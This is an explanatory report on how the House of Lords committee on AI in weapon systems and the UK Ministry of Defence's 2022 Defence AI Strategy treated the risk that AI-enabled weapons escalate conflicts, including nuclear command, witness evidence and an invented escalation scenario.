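# How the British Parliament and Government Have Treated the Risk that AI Weapons Escalate Conflict

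## The Lords inquiry and the terms it used

British policy on artificial intelligence in weapons is based on a strategy the Ministry of Defence (MOD) published in June 2022. During 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, examined that policy, and on 1 December it published its findings as *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*. The committee warned that weapons using AI could escalate a conflict when nobody intended it. It also asked the government to seek an international ban on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The government replied in February 2024. How much it conceded depends on the exact wording of the request and the reply, and on a Lords committee's very limited power to make a government act.

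### A committee with one task

The Lords has permanent committees on broad subjects. It also sets up special inquiry committees, usually four a session since 2012, each of which examines one question, reports within about a year and then closes. Any member can propose a subject, and the House of Lords Liaison Committee, a panel of peers, chooses among the proposals. Its *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) records that it chose from 20 that year. One of its choices was AI in weapon systems, proposed by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. The panel suggested seven questions for the inquiry, most of them about law, ethics and the 2022 strategy. Neither escalation nor nuclear weapons appeared in the questions. Those subjects came up when the committee heard witnesses. The chair opened a hearing in April 2023 by asking how such weapons might affect "speed of escalation", according to the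 transcript published by UK Parliament.

Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 31st January 2023* (2023), a copy of the official record, lists the 13 members the House appointed, some of whom were later replaced. The chair, Lord Lisvane, belongs to no party and was once Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official. Lord Browne of Ladyton was defence secretary from 2006 to 2008. Lord Houghton of Richmond, a retired general, was chief of the defence staff, the professional head of the armed forces, from 2013 to 2016. Lord Hamilton of Epsom and Baroness Symons of Vernham Dean were both former defence ministers. The Bishop of Coventry was also a member.

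Given its membership, the committee's warning about escalation is hard to attribute to a dislike of weapons. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones and gave evidence to the inquiry, complained that the members came from the core of the political and military establishment and that some struggled with the technology. Lord Hamilton told the House in April 2024, in the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024), that he had feared the committee would turn out "somewhat Luddite" and was relieved when it did not. In the same debate, Lord Houghton, who declared advisory roles with three companies interested in AI for defence, asked ministers not to let undue caution hold back progress.

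The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Lord Lisvane's PoliticsHome article, *Autonomous weapons can transform the nature of warfare*, listed AI professionals, academics, international lawyers, industry, and retired soldiers and civil servants among them. Two computer scientists, Muffy Calder and Adrian Weller, served as specialist advisers on technical matters. The ministry gave evidence in public and briefed members in private, so the published record does not include everything members knew.

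### Powers, and the two-month deadline

Like other select committees, this one had the power to "send for persons, papers and records". Witnesses nearly always come willingly. According to *Select committees*, a chapter of the House of Lords' procedure guide, a committee issues a summons only when someone has refused repeated invitations and the inquiry cannot do without their evidence. Committees cannot summon members of the Commons or anyone outside British jurisdiction.

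The committee cannot compel the government to do more than reply. Ministers may ignore any recommendation, and the committee could not stop a weapons programme or withhold money from one. The Lords guide describes even the reply as only an undertaking, to be met in writing "if possible, within two months of publication", although the Electoral Reform Society's *What is a Select Committee?* says governments are legally obliged to respond. The undertaking is in the Osmotherly Rules, the government's guidance to departments on dealing with select committees. The penalty for a late reply is inclusion in a list of overdue replies that the House publishes every Monday. Departments still miss the deadline. In March 2026 the leader of the Lords, Baroness Smith of Basildon, said that 29 Lords reports had gone without a timely answer since September 2024, in a written answer reproduced in Parallel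 Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026).

The government's two months to reply ran out on 1 February 2024, and it replied just under three weeks late. The delay did little harm. The bigger problem was that the committee no longer existed by then, so it could not call ministers back to explain a vague paragraph. Its former members could still speak in the debate that normally follows a reply, but the motion for that debate only "takes note" of the report and binds nobody. The Liaison Committee can also follow up an old inquiry, as it did with a 2018 Lords report on AI.

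The main dates are these:

- June 2022: the ministry published its Defence AI Strategy, with a policy statement on ethics called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.
- 7 December 2022: the Liaison Committee recommended an inquiry into AI in weapon systems.
- 31 January 2023: the House appointed the committee and told it to report by 30 November.
- 6 March 2023: the committee called for evidence, as Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* (2023) reported, and it began hearings that month.
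- 1 December 2023: the committee published its report.
- 19 February 2024: the government published its reply. (That is the date on the government's own website; UK Parliament's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024) has 21 February.)
- 19 April 2024: the Lords debated the report and the reply together.

### Three kinds of escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to and including nuclear use. Strategists commonly classify it by what the escalating side intended.

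Deliberate escalation is a step that a state takes knowing it will make a conflict more serious. For example, Germany resumed unrestricted submarine warfare in February 1917 although its leaders expected this would probably bring the United States into the war.

Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not foresee how the act will affect the other side. For example, American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border in the autumn of 1950. China then entered the war in strength, which Washington had not expected.

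Accidental escalation starts with an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The bombing killed three Chinese citizens and caused a crisis between the United States and China, which had no part in the war.

The difference between the last two matters for AI because they call for different remedies. Better testing might prevent a weapon from misreading its sensors and firing on the wrong ship. But a weapon can also work exactly as its designers meant and still alarm an opponent, who mistakes its fast automatic response for the start of an attack. Testing the weapon on its own won't reveal that risk, because it depends on how the opponent interprets the weapon's behaviour.

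The committee's own terms were less precise. Its public summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), refers to states escalating to nuclear use "either intentionally or accidentally", with no separate term for inadvertent escalation. The warning that became recommendation 18 refers to "unintended" increases in risk, which could cover both inadvertent and accidental escalation.

### Autonomous weapons

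An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets with little or no further human action. Such weapons need not be new or use AI in the modern sense. Phalanx, a gun that protects Royal Navy ships from incoming missiles, can work under manual control or find and fire at targets by itself. Lord Hamilton recalled that when members asked witnesses from the Stop Killer Robots campaign about Phalanx, the witnesses said their case did not apply to it. AI extends this autonomy to harder problems, such as telling a military vehicle from a civilian one in a cluttered picture.

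Britain has no official definition of an AWS, but the committee proposed definitions for "fully" and "partially" autonomous systems. A fully autonomous system can, once activated, identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. A partially autonomous system has some degree of decision-making in critical functions such as identifying or engaging a target. The ministry uses NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated", but Lord Browne objected that the definition of "autonomous" relies on terms like "goals" and "parameters" that nobody has defined. He told the House that making policy this way was like cutting a suit for a man whose measurements are secret.

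The gap weakens any promise not to use AWS in ways that could escalate a conflict, because such a promise depends on agreement about which weapons it covers.

### Nuclear command, and who gives the order in Britain

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. It includes early-warning radars, the analysts who interpret their data and the radio links that carry orders to submarines. AI could be used in any of these parts. Lord Lisvane mentioned better detection in early-warning systems, help for analysts comparing intelligence from several sources, and protection of the networks against cyberattack. None of these uses would let a machine decide to launch, though the first two could influence what the person deciding believes.

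In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. All the country's own nuclear weapons are Trident missiles on four Vanguard-class submarines, and the Royal Navy has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. The submarine's crew must authenticate the prime minister's order before they can fire. Each prime minister also writes sealed instructions, called letters of last resort, for the commander to open if an attack has destroyed the government.

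An enemy can't easily find Britain's submarine on patrol, so Britain does not have to fire within minutes of a warning to avoid losing its missiles. A state that keeps its missiles in fixed silos may feel that pressure. The danger that AI will shorten the time for a nuclear decision is therefore greater for some nuclear powers than for others, and British restraint alone would not remove it.

### Judging an answer

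Lord Lisvane found six things to welcome in the government's reply and gave it "two cheers so far". A verdict on the whole does not show what became of any one request, and the committee had made many. The government listed 36 conclusions and recommendations and numbered them, which is how the request about unintended escalation came to be recommendation 18 and the one about nuclear command recommendation 19. A conclusion only states a finding. A recommendation asks for something, and the answer to it can take one of five forms:

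- Accepted: the government agrees and commits itself to what the committee asked, or shows that it is already doing it.
- Accepted in part: it commits itself to some of the request, or to all of it under a condition that narrows it.
- Replaced with a different commitment: it leaves the request aside and promises something else on the same subject.
- Rejected: it states that it will not do what the committee asked.
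- Unanswered: it writes about the subject, or about nothing relevant, without taking a position on the request.

Whether the government accepted a recommendation is best judged by what it committed to do, because the polite wording of official replies can be misleading. The government clearly accepted recommendation 27, which asked for plans to make Britain a leader in responsible standards for military AI. In the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), ministers wrote that the government "entirely agrees", and they pointed to a rulebook that the ministry was about to issue and to work already under way with NATO and other partners. They also wrote "entirely agrees" in reply to recommendation 26, which asked how Britain would apply at home both the ministry's five ethical principles for AI and a set of draft articles on autonomous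 weapons that Britain had co-sponsored at the United Nations. However, the rest of that reply discusses the principles and leaves out the articles.

The UK Government rejected recommendation 5, which asked it to adopt a definition of autonomous weapon systems (AWS). It said it respected the committee's argument but "does not agree", and that it did not intend to adopt any official definition "at this time". Ministers feared that campaigners would use a British definition as the starting point for a treaty banning whole types of weapon while Russia was at war in Ukraine. They also argued that a definition based on what a system could do might cover weapons whose controls stop them from ever acting autonomously. The committee had pointed out that other states had adopted flexible definitions, but the government did not explain in its answer why Britain could not do the same.

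## Escalation and speed in the 2022 Defence AI Strategy

On 15 June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence published two documents setting out the policy that the Lords committee later examined. The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) runs to 63 pages before its annexes and covers recruitment, data, procurement, research and diplomacy. Its companion, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), is a 13-page policy statement on ethics, safety and law. Jeremy Quin (2022), the minister for defence procurement, said in a written statement in Hansard, Parliament's official record, that the strategy would modernise the armed forces and "secure our military edge". He said the companion set out a "robust controls framework" for all military uses of AI.

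The Defence AI Strategy contains a serious account of how AI could escalate a conflict, and a much longer case for deciding and fighting faster. The Ministry of Defence did not explain how Britain could decide and fight faster without making such escalation more likely.

### The passages on escalation

The word "escalation" occurs four times in the main text of the strategy, all between pages 56 and 59, in the chapter on Britain's influence on AI abroad (chapter 5). The word does not occur in the chapters on what the armed forces should buy and how they should use it.

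The Defence AI Strategy discusses escalation most fully on page 56. The UK Ministry of Defence expected AI-enabled forces to become more numerous and operate faster. Other states might find them hard to tell apart from ordinary forces, yet they could "display unexpected behaviours". Somebody might intend the behaviour, several systems might interact unpredictably, or an enemy might have tampered with the software. Some systems would malfunction, especially if a state cut corners on safety "in the rush to field new battlefield capability". With more autonomous platforms and less human involvement, such behaviour could lead to "spirals of violence and escalation".

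This covers both accidental and inadvertent escalation, though the ministry used neither term. A malfunction would cause the first kind, and two systems that provoke each other while working as designed would be closer to the second. The ministry also wrote that in a crisis it might be "crucial to know" whether a system used AI and to what degree. A government whose airspace a drone has entered, for example, would want to know whether a commander sent it there or its software made a navigation error.

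Page 58 deals with strategic stability, which usually means that no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis. The ministry thought new weapons of mass destruction or AI built into strategic systems could undermine this stability. Threats to satellites, early-warning systems and computer networks had already complicated nuclear deterrence, and AI might disrupt it further by "encouraging machine-speed escalation". The ministry did not define that phrase, which presumably means an exchange between automated systems that becomes more serious before people can step in.

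The ministry then said that AI might instead improve stability, because better modelling and better-informed decisions could reduce the risk of "miscalculation and unintended escalation" (pages 58–59). It offered no evidence for either possibility and did not say which it thought more likely.

Several other passages concern misunderstanding without mentioning escalation. On page 51 the ministry listed "accidents or misunderstandings involving AI-enabled systems" among possible dramatic problems. On page 54 it wrote that the novelty of some uses "creates risks of miscalculation or misunderstanding", and that a state's strength in AI is hard to measure. (A state that can't measure its rival's strength may overestimate it, or may underestimate it and attack as a result.) The executive summary promises dialogue to reduce "strategic error, misinterpretation and miscalculation" (page 7).

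On page 58, the ministry proposed to learn from industries such as finance, which have found ways to limit shocks in fast and competitive markets, but it gave the idea too little space. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall too quickly. Two hostile armed forces would have to agree on such a halt beforehand, because nobody could impose it on them as an exchange does on its traders.

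The ministry's main worry about proliferation was states that deliberately pass technology to armed groups or proxies (page 54). It wanted to counter the "potentially destabilising effect of AI proliferation" through export controls and existing arms control bodies, but accepted that many forms of AI would be available to everyone.

### The case for speed

In the strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that new technologies are likely to "compress decision times dramatically" and will often demand responses "at machine speed" (page 5). It quoted its 2021 command paper, which said that the speed and effectiveness of AI might decide future wars, and concluded that Britain had to respond rapidly. The first of the strategy's four "priority outcomes" is "decision advantage", which includes a higher operational tempo and machine-speed responses to threats (pages 6 and 35).

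Speed here covers two things. One is how fast the armed forces adopt new systems, and the other is how fast they act once they have them. The strategy treats both as advantages, but chapter 5 and the executive summary also contain the material for a case against each:

| Subject | Speed as an advantage | Speed as a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting new systems | Britain must deploy algorithms "faster than our adversaries" (p. 17) | A "rush to field" new weapons can compromise safety (p. 56) |
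| Conducting operations | AI should "increase operational tempo" (pp. 6, 35) | Fast AI-enabled forces may behave unexpectedly (p. 56) |
| Responding to threats | Forces must respond "at machine (rather than human) speed" (p. 36) | AI may encourage "machine-speed escalation" (p. 58) |
| Making decisions | A planning trial was a step towards "machine-speed command and control" (p. 10) | The tempo of operations may "tax the limits of human understanding" (p. 5) |

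The case is strongest for missile defence. In the policy statement, the UK Ministry of Defence gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound (page 3). A missile at that speed covers 50 kilometres in about 30 seconds. A crew that had to approve each shot might be too late, so the ship may need defences that detect the missile and fire by themselves. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior civil servant, made a similar point to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee in September 2023. He cited the American Patriot batteries in Ukraine, which he said were intercepting Russian attacks that people could not have stopped unaided (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

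The 2022 Defence AI Strategy argues for speed without separating missile defence from planning. An interceptor aimed at an incoming missile destroys a machine that is already attacking, and the decision to defend the ship is hardly in doubt. The case for speed in missile defence does not justify planning attacks just as fast, because a plan decides where a force moves and what it does next, and an opponent may misread either. In a May 2021 trial described on page 10 of the strategy, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade, on exercise in Estonia, tested software that analysed terrain and other data to help them plan. It planned much faster than the human team, with results that the UK Ministry of Defence rated equal or better.

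Adopting systems quickly brings its own risks. The ministry wanted an organisation "prepared to tolerate increased risk" (page 17), and it wanted to test some algorithms within hours (page 27). But teams were to begin with projects of low technical, ethical and operational risk (page 33), keep testing systems after they entered service, and reduce risks as far as was reasonably practicable (page 27). These rules are sensible for preventing malfunctions, but they do not require anyone to consider how another state would react to a system that works.

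### Whether the documents reconcile the two aims

The policy statement comes closest to a reconciliation on page 3, where the UK Ministry of Defence argued that people can control a fast weapon without watching it in real time, by setting limits on its behaviour beforehand. It also argued that speed and accuracy rarely require giving a machine much discretion, and that a more autonomous system is not necessarily more capable. This is the idea behind "context-appropriate human involvement", the ministry's standard for AI weapons.

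Limits set beforehand can keep a weapon from firing at the wrong kind of target or outside a given area. They are less useful against the interactions described on page 56 of the strategy, because the designers of a British system don't know the limits on the system it will meet. That system's owner has good reason to keep those limits secret.

If software produces in minutes a plan that once took hours, a commander could use the time saved to check the plan and consider how the enemy will interpret it, which might reduce the risk of escalation. The strategy comes close to making this argument, since one of its aims is to free people for work that needs judgement (page 6). But the UK Ministry of Defence presented the Estonian trial as progress towards faster command, and did not ask commanders to keep any of the saved time for deliberation.

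The rest of the strategy's response was diplomatic. Britain would adopt AI quickly while working with other states on rules to make the consequences less dangerous. This policy is coherent if the diplomacy succeeds, but the strategy contains no provision for slowing adoption if it fails.

When the ministry weighed speed against anything else, it was usually law or ethics. On page 36 of the strategy, it promised to respond at machine speed "without compromising our values". James Cartlidge, who was procurement minister by September 2023, described the same balance to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, saying that Britain had to stay ahead of its adversaries and remain within international law. Neither condition rules out escalation. International humanitarian law governs how armed forces fight, and chiefly protects civilians. An attack on a military radar station can be lawful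 and still alarm a nuclear power that relies on the radar for warning of a missile strike.

### Adversaries' AI and Britain's own

In its account of hostile AI on pages 11 to 13 of the strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence named Russia's S-70 Okhotnik, a 25-ton uncrewed combat aircraft, and described a 2017 attack in which Houthi forces from Yemen badly damaged a Saudi frigate with an uncrewed boat full of explosives. The ministry expected adversaries to use AI in ways that Britain would find unacceptable "on legal, ethical or safety grounds", and to attack British AI, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. The strategy lists "accelerated military operations" among potential threats on page 12, but calls it decision advantage when Britain speeds up its own operations.

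The risks the ministry attributed to its own systems mostly concern reliability and fairness. It accepted that unexpected results could have "particularly significant consequences" in military operations (page 14) and that AI is harder to test than earlier software (page 27). It also recognised that British systems would have weaknesses an enemy could exploit (page 36). Any of these problems could lead to an accident, but the ministry did not say plainly anywhere in the strategy that a British system could escalate a conflict.

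The warning on page 56 refers to "AI-enabled force elements" in general, without specifying whose. These must include British ones, since the rest of the strategy is about acquiring them. The committee was more direct in recommendation 18, which concerned what the British government itself might do with autonomous weapons.

The ministry wrote on page 59 that if an adversary attacked with AI, Britain would consider "the way in which AI was used", as well as the harm done, when deciding how to respond. This is meant to deter reckless use. But the ministry also says that when an AI system behaves strangely, a government may struggle to tell whether it was acting as intended, malfunctioning or hacked. If Britain mistook a malfunction for recklessness, this policy could make its response harsher.

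### The five ethical principles

The policy statement sets five principles for all of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI, from office software to weapons (pages 9–11). The ministry developed them over 18 months with the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and consulted more than 100 experts.

- Human-centricity: teams must assess how a system affects people, including civilians and the targets of an attack, throughout its life.
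- Responsibility: people remain accountable for what a system does, and it must be clear how they control it.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must know enough about how it behaves and where it can fail.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible for a system must act to reduce unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
- Reliability: a system must be robust and secure, and must perform as its designers intended.

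None of the five principles mentions escalation, and neither does the rest of the policy statement, which also leaves out strategic stability, proliferation and nuclear weapons. The principle on harm comes closest, because its explanation refers to "unintended military harms due to system unpredictability" (page 11). An official could take that phrase to include escalation, but the text then identifies discrimination as the main concern. The ministry did observe, under the heading of responsibility, that greater speed may complicate human control (page 9). It concluded that people must stay accountable, which does little to prevent an escalation, though it establishes who is responsible afterwards.

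One item in the statement's list of challenges for AI projects is more relevant to escalation. On page 4, the ministry wrote that AI may have unintended effects on human behaviour by creating certain incentives or by influencing other systems. That description would cover a foreign commander who fires early for fear of a fast British weapon, but the ministry does not take up the idea in the examples and instructions that follow.

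A panel on AI ethics, convened by the ministry and chaired by its second most senior civil servant, helped write the principles. Its members included other officials, a serving general, several academics and Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns on weapons and the protection of civilians. But the panel had no part in the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety (page 12), the two areas where escalation would most naturally have come up. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) still presents the five principles as the basis of policy, with detailed rules that the ministry added in 2024.

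### Human political control

The strategy is also the earliest known source for the wording of the commitment that the government gave the committee instead of a ban on AI in nuclear command. The UK Ministry of Defence promised to keep "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, and said this would hold "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The commitment appears in the executive summary on page 7 and in bold on page 59, where the ministry also encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar one.

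The word "political" ties the promise to elected leaders, which in Britain means the prime minister. The clause about strategic systems allows for AI to be used somewhere in them, so the commitment did not exclude it.

Ministers have repeated the sentence almost word for word since. Baroness Goldie, a Conservative defence minister, used it in the Lords in March 2023, as the committee was starting its hearings (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). Lord Coaker, a Labour defence minister, gave the same assurance in a written answer in February 2025, after the 2024 change of government (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). In May 2025 his colleague Luke Pollard replaced "any use" of AI with "any potential application", according to Parallel Parliament. Both men declined to discuss nuclear command in detail, so the change in wording may not be significant.

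### What the ministry promised to do

Chapter 5 of the strategy contains these undertakings on strategic risk:

- Restrict the movement of components and hardware that significantly improve military AI, apply suitable controls to data, and work with other states to prevent proliferation and misuse (page 55).
- Develop proposals with allies for codes of conduct and other "confidence-building measures", meaning steps that make one side's military behaviour easier for the other to interpret (page 58).
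- Share good practice on testing AI weapons and reviewing their legality, and engage with potential adversaries as well as friends (page 58).
- Study the strategic effects of military AI with allies, academics and civil society, and contribute the ministry's expertise to wider government work through war games and similar exercises (page 58).
- Seek dialogue among nuclear states, and between them and states without nuclear weapons, to reduce the risk of error and miscalculation (page 59).
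- Study how AI affects the connected fields of cyber operations, space and nuclear weapons (page 59).
- Keep human political control of British nuclear weapons and encourage other nuclear states to do the same (page 59).

Nearly all of these sentences have "we" as their subject. The UK Ministry of Defence did not make a named official or unit responsible for any of them, and it gave no dates. But the second permanent secretary and the vice-chief of the defence staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, were to oversee the strategy as a whole (page 63). The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team in the ministry, set the general rules on the second permanent secretary's behalf (page 30). Laurence Lee was second permanent secretary, a civil service post, in June 2022. By September 2023 the post was held by Lincoln, who told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee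 that he answered to ministers for carrying out the strategy.

The few deadlines were administrative. Each main part of the ministry had six months to respond formally to the strategy (page 61). A board chaired by the same two officials would review progress every year and oversee a revision of the strategy after two years, in mid-2024 (page 63). The first of the four "immediate priorities" on page 61 was to reorganise the ministry's data. The others concerned its new AI centre, the ethical policy and technical plans, and strategic risk was not among the four.

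The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, commented on parts of earlier drafts of the strategy. It welcomed the ministry's promise to consider "extreme and even existential risks" (pages 7 and 58), which it said reflected its own advice. It also recommended a separate advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence, but the strategy does not provide for one. Such a panel could have reviewed progress on the promises in chapter 5 each year.

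The promises had no deadlines or owners, so nobody could say that one was overdue when the government replied to the committee in February 2024. The government could still have reported results in that reply, such as a draft code of conduct, a finished study of AI and nuclear risk, or talks with a potential adversary.

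## How witnesses said AI could escalate a conflict

In the spring of 2023 the committee asked witnesses how AI could make a conflict worse. They described four ways, apart from those involving nuclear weapons. Weapons may react faster than people can deliberate. A government may not know how many decisions its opponent has left to machines. Either side may misread the other's signals, and some attacks may be hard to attribute. The committee's later warning about unintended escalation drew on this evidence, which was mostly reasoning and comparisons, plus one war game.

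The fullest discussion took place on 20 April 2023. One witness, Keith Dear, ran a research centre at the Japanese technology company Fujitsu but spoke for himself. He had been an intelligence officer for 18 years and had advised a prime minister on science and technology. Kenneth Payne was professor of strategy at King's College London. James Black worked for RAND Europe, part of the American research organisation RAND. Courtney Bowman worked for Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces.

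### Reactions faster than people can deliberate

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told the first hearing on 23 March that operators cannot prevent an unlawful or unnecessary attack when processes run "beyond human cognition", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords AI weapons committee holds first evidence session*. If an automated weapon detects an object, classifies it and fires within a few seconds, an operator can watch but has no time to form a judgement. Hinds was concerned with the law, but an unnecessary attack can also start a war.

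Charles Ovink of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee on 30 March that faster analysis could help leaders understand a situation, but could also shorten the time they have to decide. Burgess Laird of RAND had made a similar argument about a crisis between the United States and Russia in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He wrote that once military action moves faster than political decisions, leaders have little chance to exchange messages or look for a diplomatic way out. Commanders normally want to act before the enemy can respond. Laird thought this was more dangerous against a nuclear power than against Iraq or Serbia, because a state that fears losing at machine speed may escalate to avoid it.

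On 20 April Dear compared this with share trading. He told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that computers now make trades in 0.004 seconds, and that markets use a "speed bump", a small deliberate delay, to protect against errors. (The American exchange IEX, for example, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second.) That is too short for a person to do anything useful, but the delay helps because other machines are checking the trades. Dear expected armed forces to do the same, with one AI system guarding another.

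Dear had in mind a military accident equivalent to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour. He thought that if safeguards were in place, AI would probably leave the number of such events in war "broadly flat", although the methods of preventing them would change.

This was the most reassuring evidence about speed, and it came from someone who knew both the armed forces and the technology. But the witness was extrapolating from finance, where mistakes are easier to undo. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades after the 2010 crash, but a missile strike cannot be undone. A guardian system must also recognise errors. It might catch software that has mistaken an airliner for a bomber, but not a weapon that alarms the other side while working as designed.

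Dear also said that a one-millisecond speed bump reportedly costs a trading firm hundreds of millions of dollars a year if its competitors have no such delay. Regulators can make every firm accept the same delay, but "you cannot do that in war", Dear said, so each state has to choose its own delay without knowing what its opponent has chosen.

### An invented example

In an invented example, two countries, Arden and Belmark, face each other across a strait. Each has an automated air defence that takes 10 seconds to detect a threat, classify it and fire. Each government has allowed its system to fire rockets at any launcher that attacks it. The rockets take 60 seconds to cross the strait, and neither side can shoot them down. Ministers in either capital need 15 minutes to assemble and hear what has happened. One night, an Arden surveillance drone loses its satellite navigation and strays towards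 Belmark's coast.

| Time | What happens | Who can still stop the next shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Belmark's system detects the drone and classifies it as a missile | Belmark's duty officer, for 10 seconds |
| 10 seconds | Belmark's system fires an interceptor, which Arden's system classifies as an attack | Arden's duty officer, for 10 seconds |
| 20 seconds | Arden's system fires a rocket at Belmark's launcher, and Belmark's system detects it | Belmark's duty officer, for 10 seconds |
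| 30 seconds | Belmark's system fires a rocket at Arden's launcher | Nobody: both rockets are in the air |
| 40 seconds | The interceptor destroys the drone | Nobody |
| 80 to 90 seconds | The rockets hit both launchers and kill their crews | Nobody |
| 15 minutes | Ministers meet in both capitals | Ministers, who must decide whether to retaliate |

Belmark's ministers hear that a missile approached from Arden and that an Arden rocket then killed their soldiers. Arden's ministers hear that Belmark fired first. Both reports are honest. No minister had a chance to intervene during the exchange, and their last chance came when they allowed the systems to fire back, perhaps months earlier.

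The opening mistake is realistic. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew, after its software classified the aircraft as a missile. Britain and the United States were allies, so the accident did not start a fight between them. Warning systems have since become more automated. Ariga (2026) wrote in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* that if sensors detected a missile launch over the Korean peninsula today, the warning would probably be processed automatically, combined with data from other sensors and sent through military networks before it reached a person. Each of these steps saves time but gives an attacker something more to interfere with.

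Now suppose Arden makes its system wait 90 seconds before firing back. The interceptor destroys the drone and Belmark fires nothing else. Arden's duty officer sees that the shooting has stopped and cancels the rocket. Arden has lost a drone and nobody has died.

But Belmark might really be attacking, with a launcher that fires a rocket every 10 seconds. The first rockets would then land while Arden's system was still waiting, and any of them could destroy the launcher Arden was going to use. Without the pause, Arden would have fired back before the first rocket landed. Whether the pause is worth having depends on how likely Arden thinks a real attack is. That estimate will rise in a crisis, so Arden's government will feel most pressure to remove the pause when a mistake would do most harm. Payne told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that people might not keep the views they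 hold "in the calm of Westminster" about human control if the odds changed in combat.

Some precautions may be worth taking even if the other side does not take them. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop war game that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran with the Hoover Institution. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China rejected or broke them. They thought this was the best way to reduce accidents and unwanted escalation. Their conclusion does not solve Arden's problem, because following rules that help drones avoid collisions puts a force at much less of a disadvantage than holding its fire under attack, but it does count against the idea that restraint is pointless unless both sides practise it.

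### Not knowing what the other side has delegated

Belmark would have less to fear from a stray drone if it knew that Arden's system waited 90 seconds, but it has no way to find out. Payne said it was "really hard" for outsiders to know what a weapon's code permits, what its rules of engagement are, or even what it can do. He gave the example of a drone that had reportedly killed somebody in Libya without human control. Two years later people were still arguing about whether it had been fully autonomous and who had been using it. Black added that a state can change a weapon's settings at once, so even accurate knowledge of them may soon be out of date.

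This ignorance could start a war. A government that suspects its opponent has let machines decide when to fire cannot count on a human commander to hesitate, and it expects any attack to come suddenly and at full strength. If it waits, it may lose the forces it would need to respond, so it may attack first. Laird described this pressure in his article for RAND. Payne put it more bluntly to the committee, saying that "you had to jump the gun and get your retaliation in first".

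The fear of escalation may be exaggerated, since armed forces do not always give machines as much freedom as they could. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee about the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s that circles over an area, finds a radar and destroys it. Designers first meant such weapons to be fully autonomous, and later versions let an operator steer the drone and call off the attack. But a radar crew watching one approach cannot tell whether an operator is controlling it.

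Lord Lisvane suggested that good intelligence about an adversary's AI might discourage escalation, and Payne agreed that it could. Black thought this was more difficult than it sounded, because a government must now study how foreign leaders use AI as well as how they would react to its moves, while those leaders study its use of AI. The theory of deterrence that might guide both sides dates largely from the Cold War, when the adversaries were two superpowers run by people.

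Payne said that strategists understand fairly well how people think about threats, but understand machines less well. He told the committee that a year earlier he would have said machines reason very differently from people, and would have cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best players of the board game Go with moves no human would have made. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, had made him less sure. In psychological tests at Stanford, it had done about as well as a ten-year-old child at working out what other people believed. That might make a machine's behaviour easier to anticipate, but Payne pointed out that anyone who can recognise another person's false belief can also exploit it.

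Uncertainty about an opponent also affects what states buy. Payne expected armed forces to accept lower safety standards than carmakers or hospitals do, because no state wants to fall behind its rivals. Boulanin warned of a race to the bottom in which some states field unsafe systems to keep up, and said that using these systems in a conflict could make escalation more likely.

### Misread signals

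States in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do. A navy that withdraws some of its ships may be offering a pause. Laird argued in the RAND article that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opening could treat such a withdrawal as a chance to advance, or a show of resolve as preparation for an attack. He acknowledged that people make these mistakes too, but a person can at least consider whether the other side is sending a signal.

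Uncrewed weapons create a separate problem, because states have not agreed how serious it is to attack one. *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, by the American research organisation CNA, gives the example of an American underwater drone that China seized in 2016. China called the drone a hazard to navigation, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. China returned it within days. CNA also thought that states might be more willing to act aggressively when they put none of their own people at risk.

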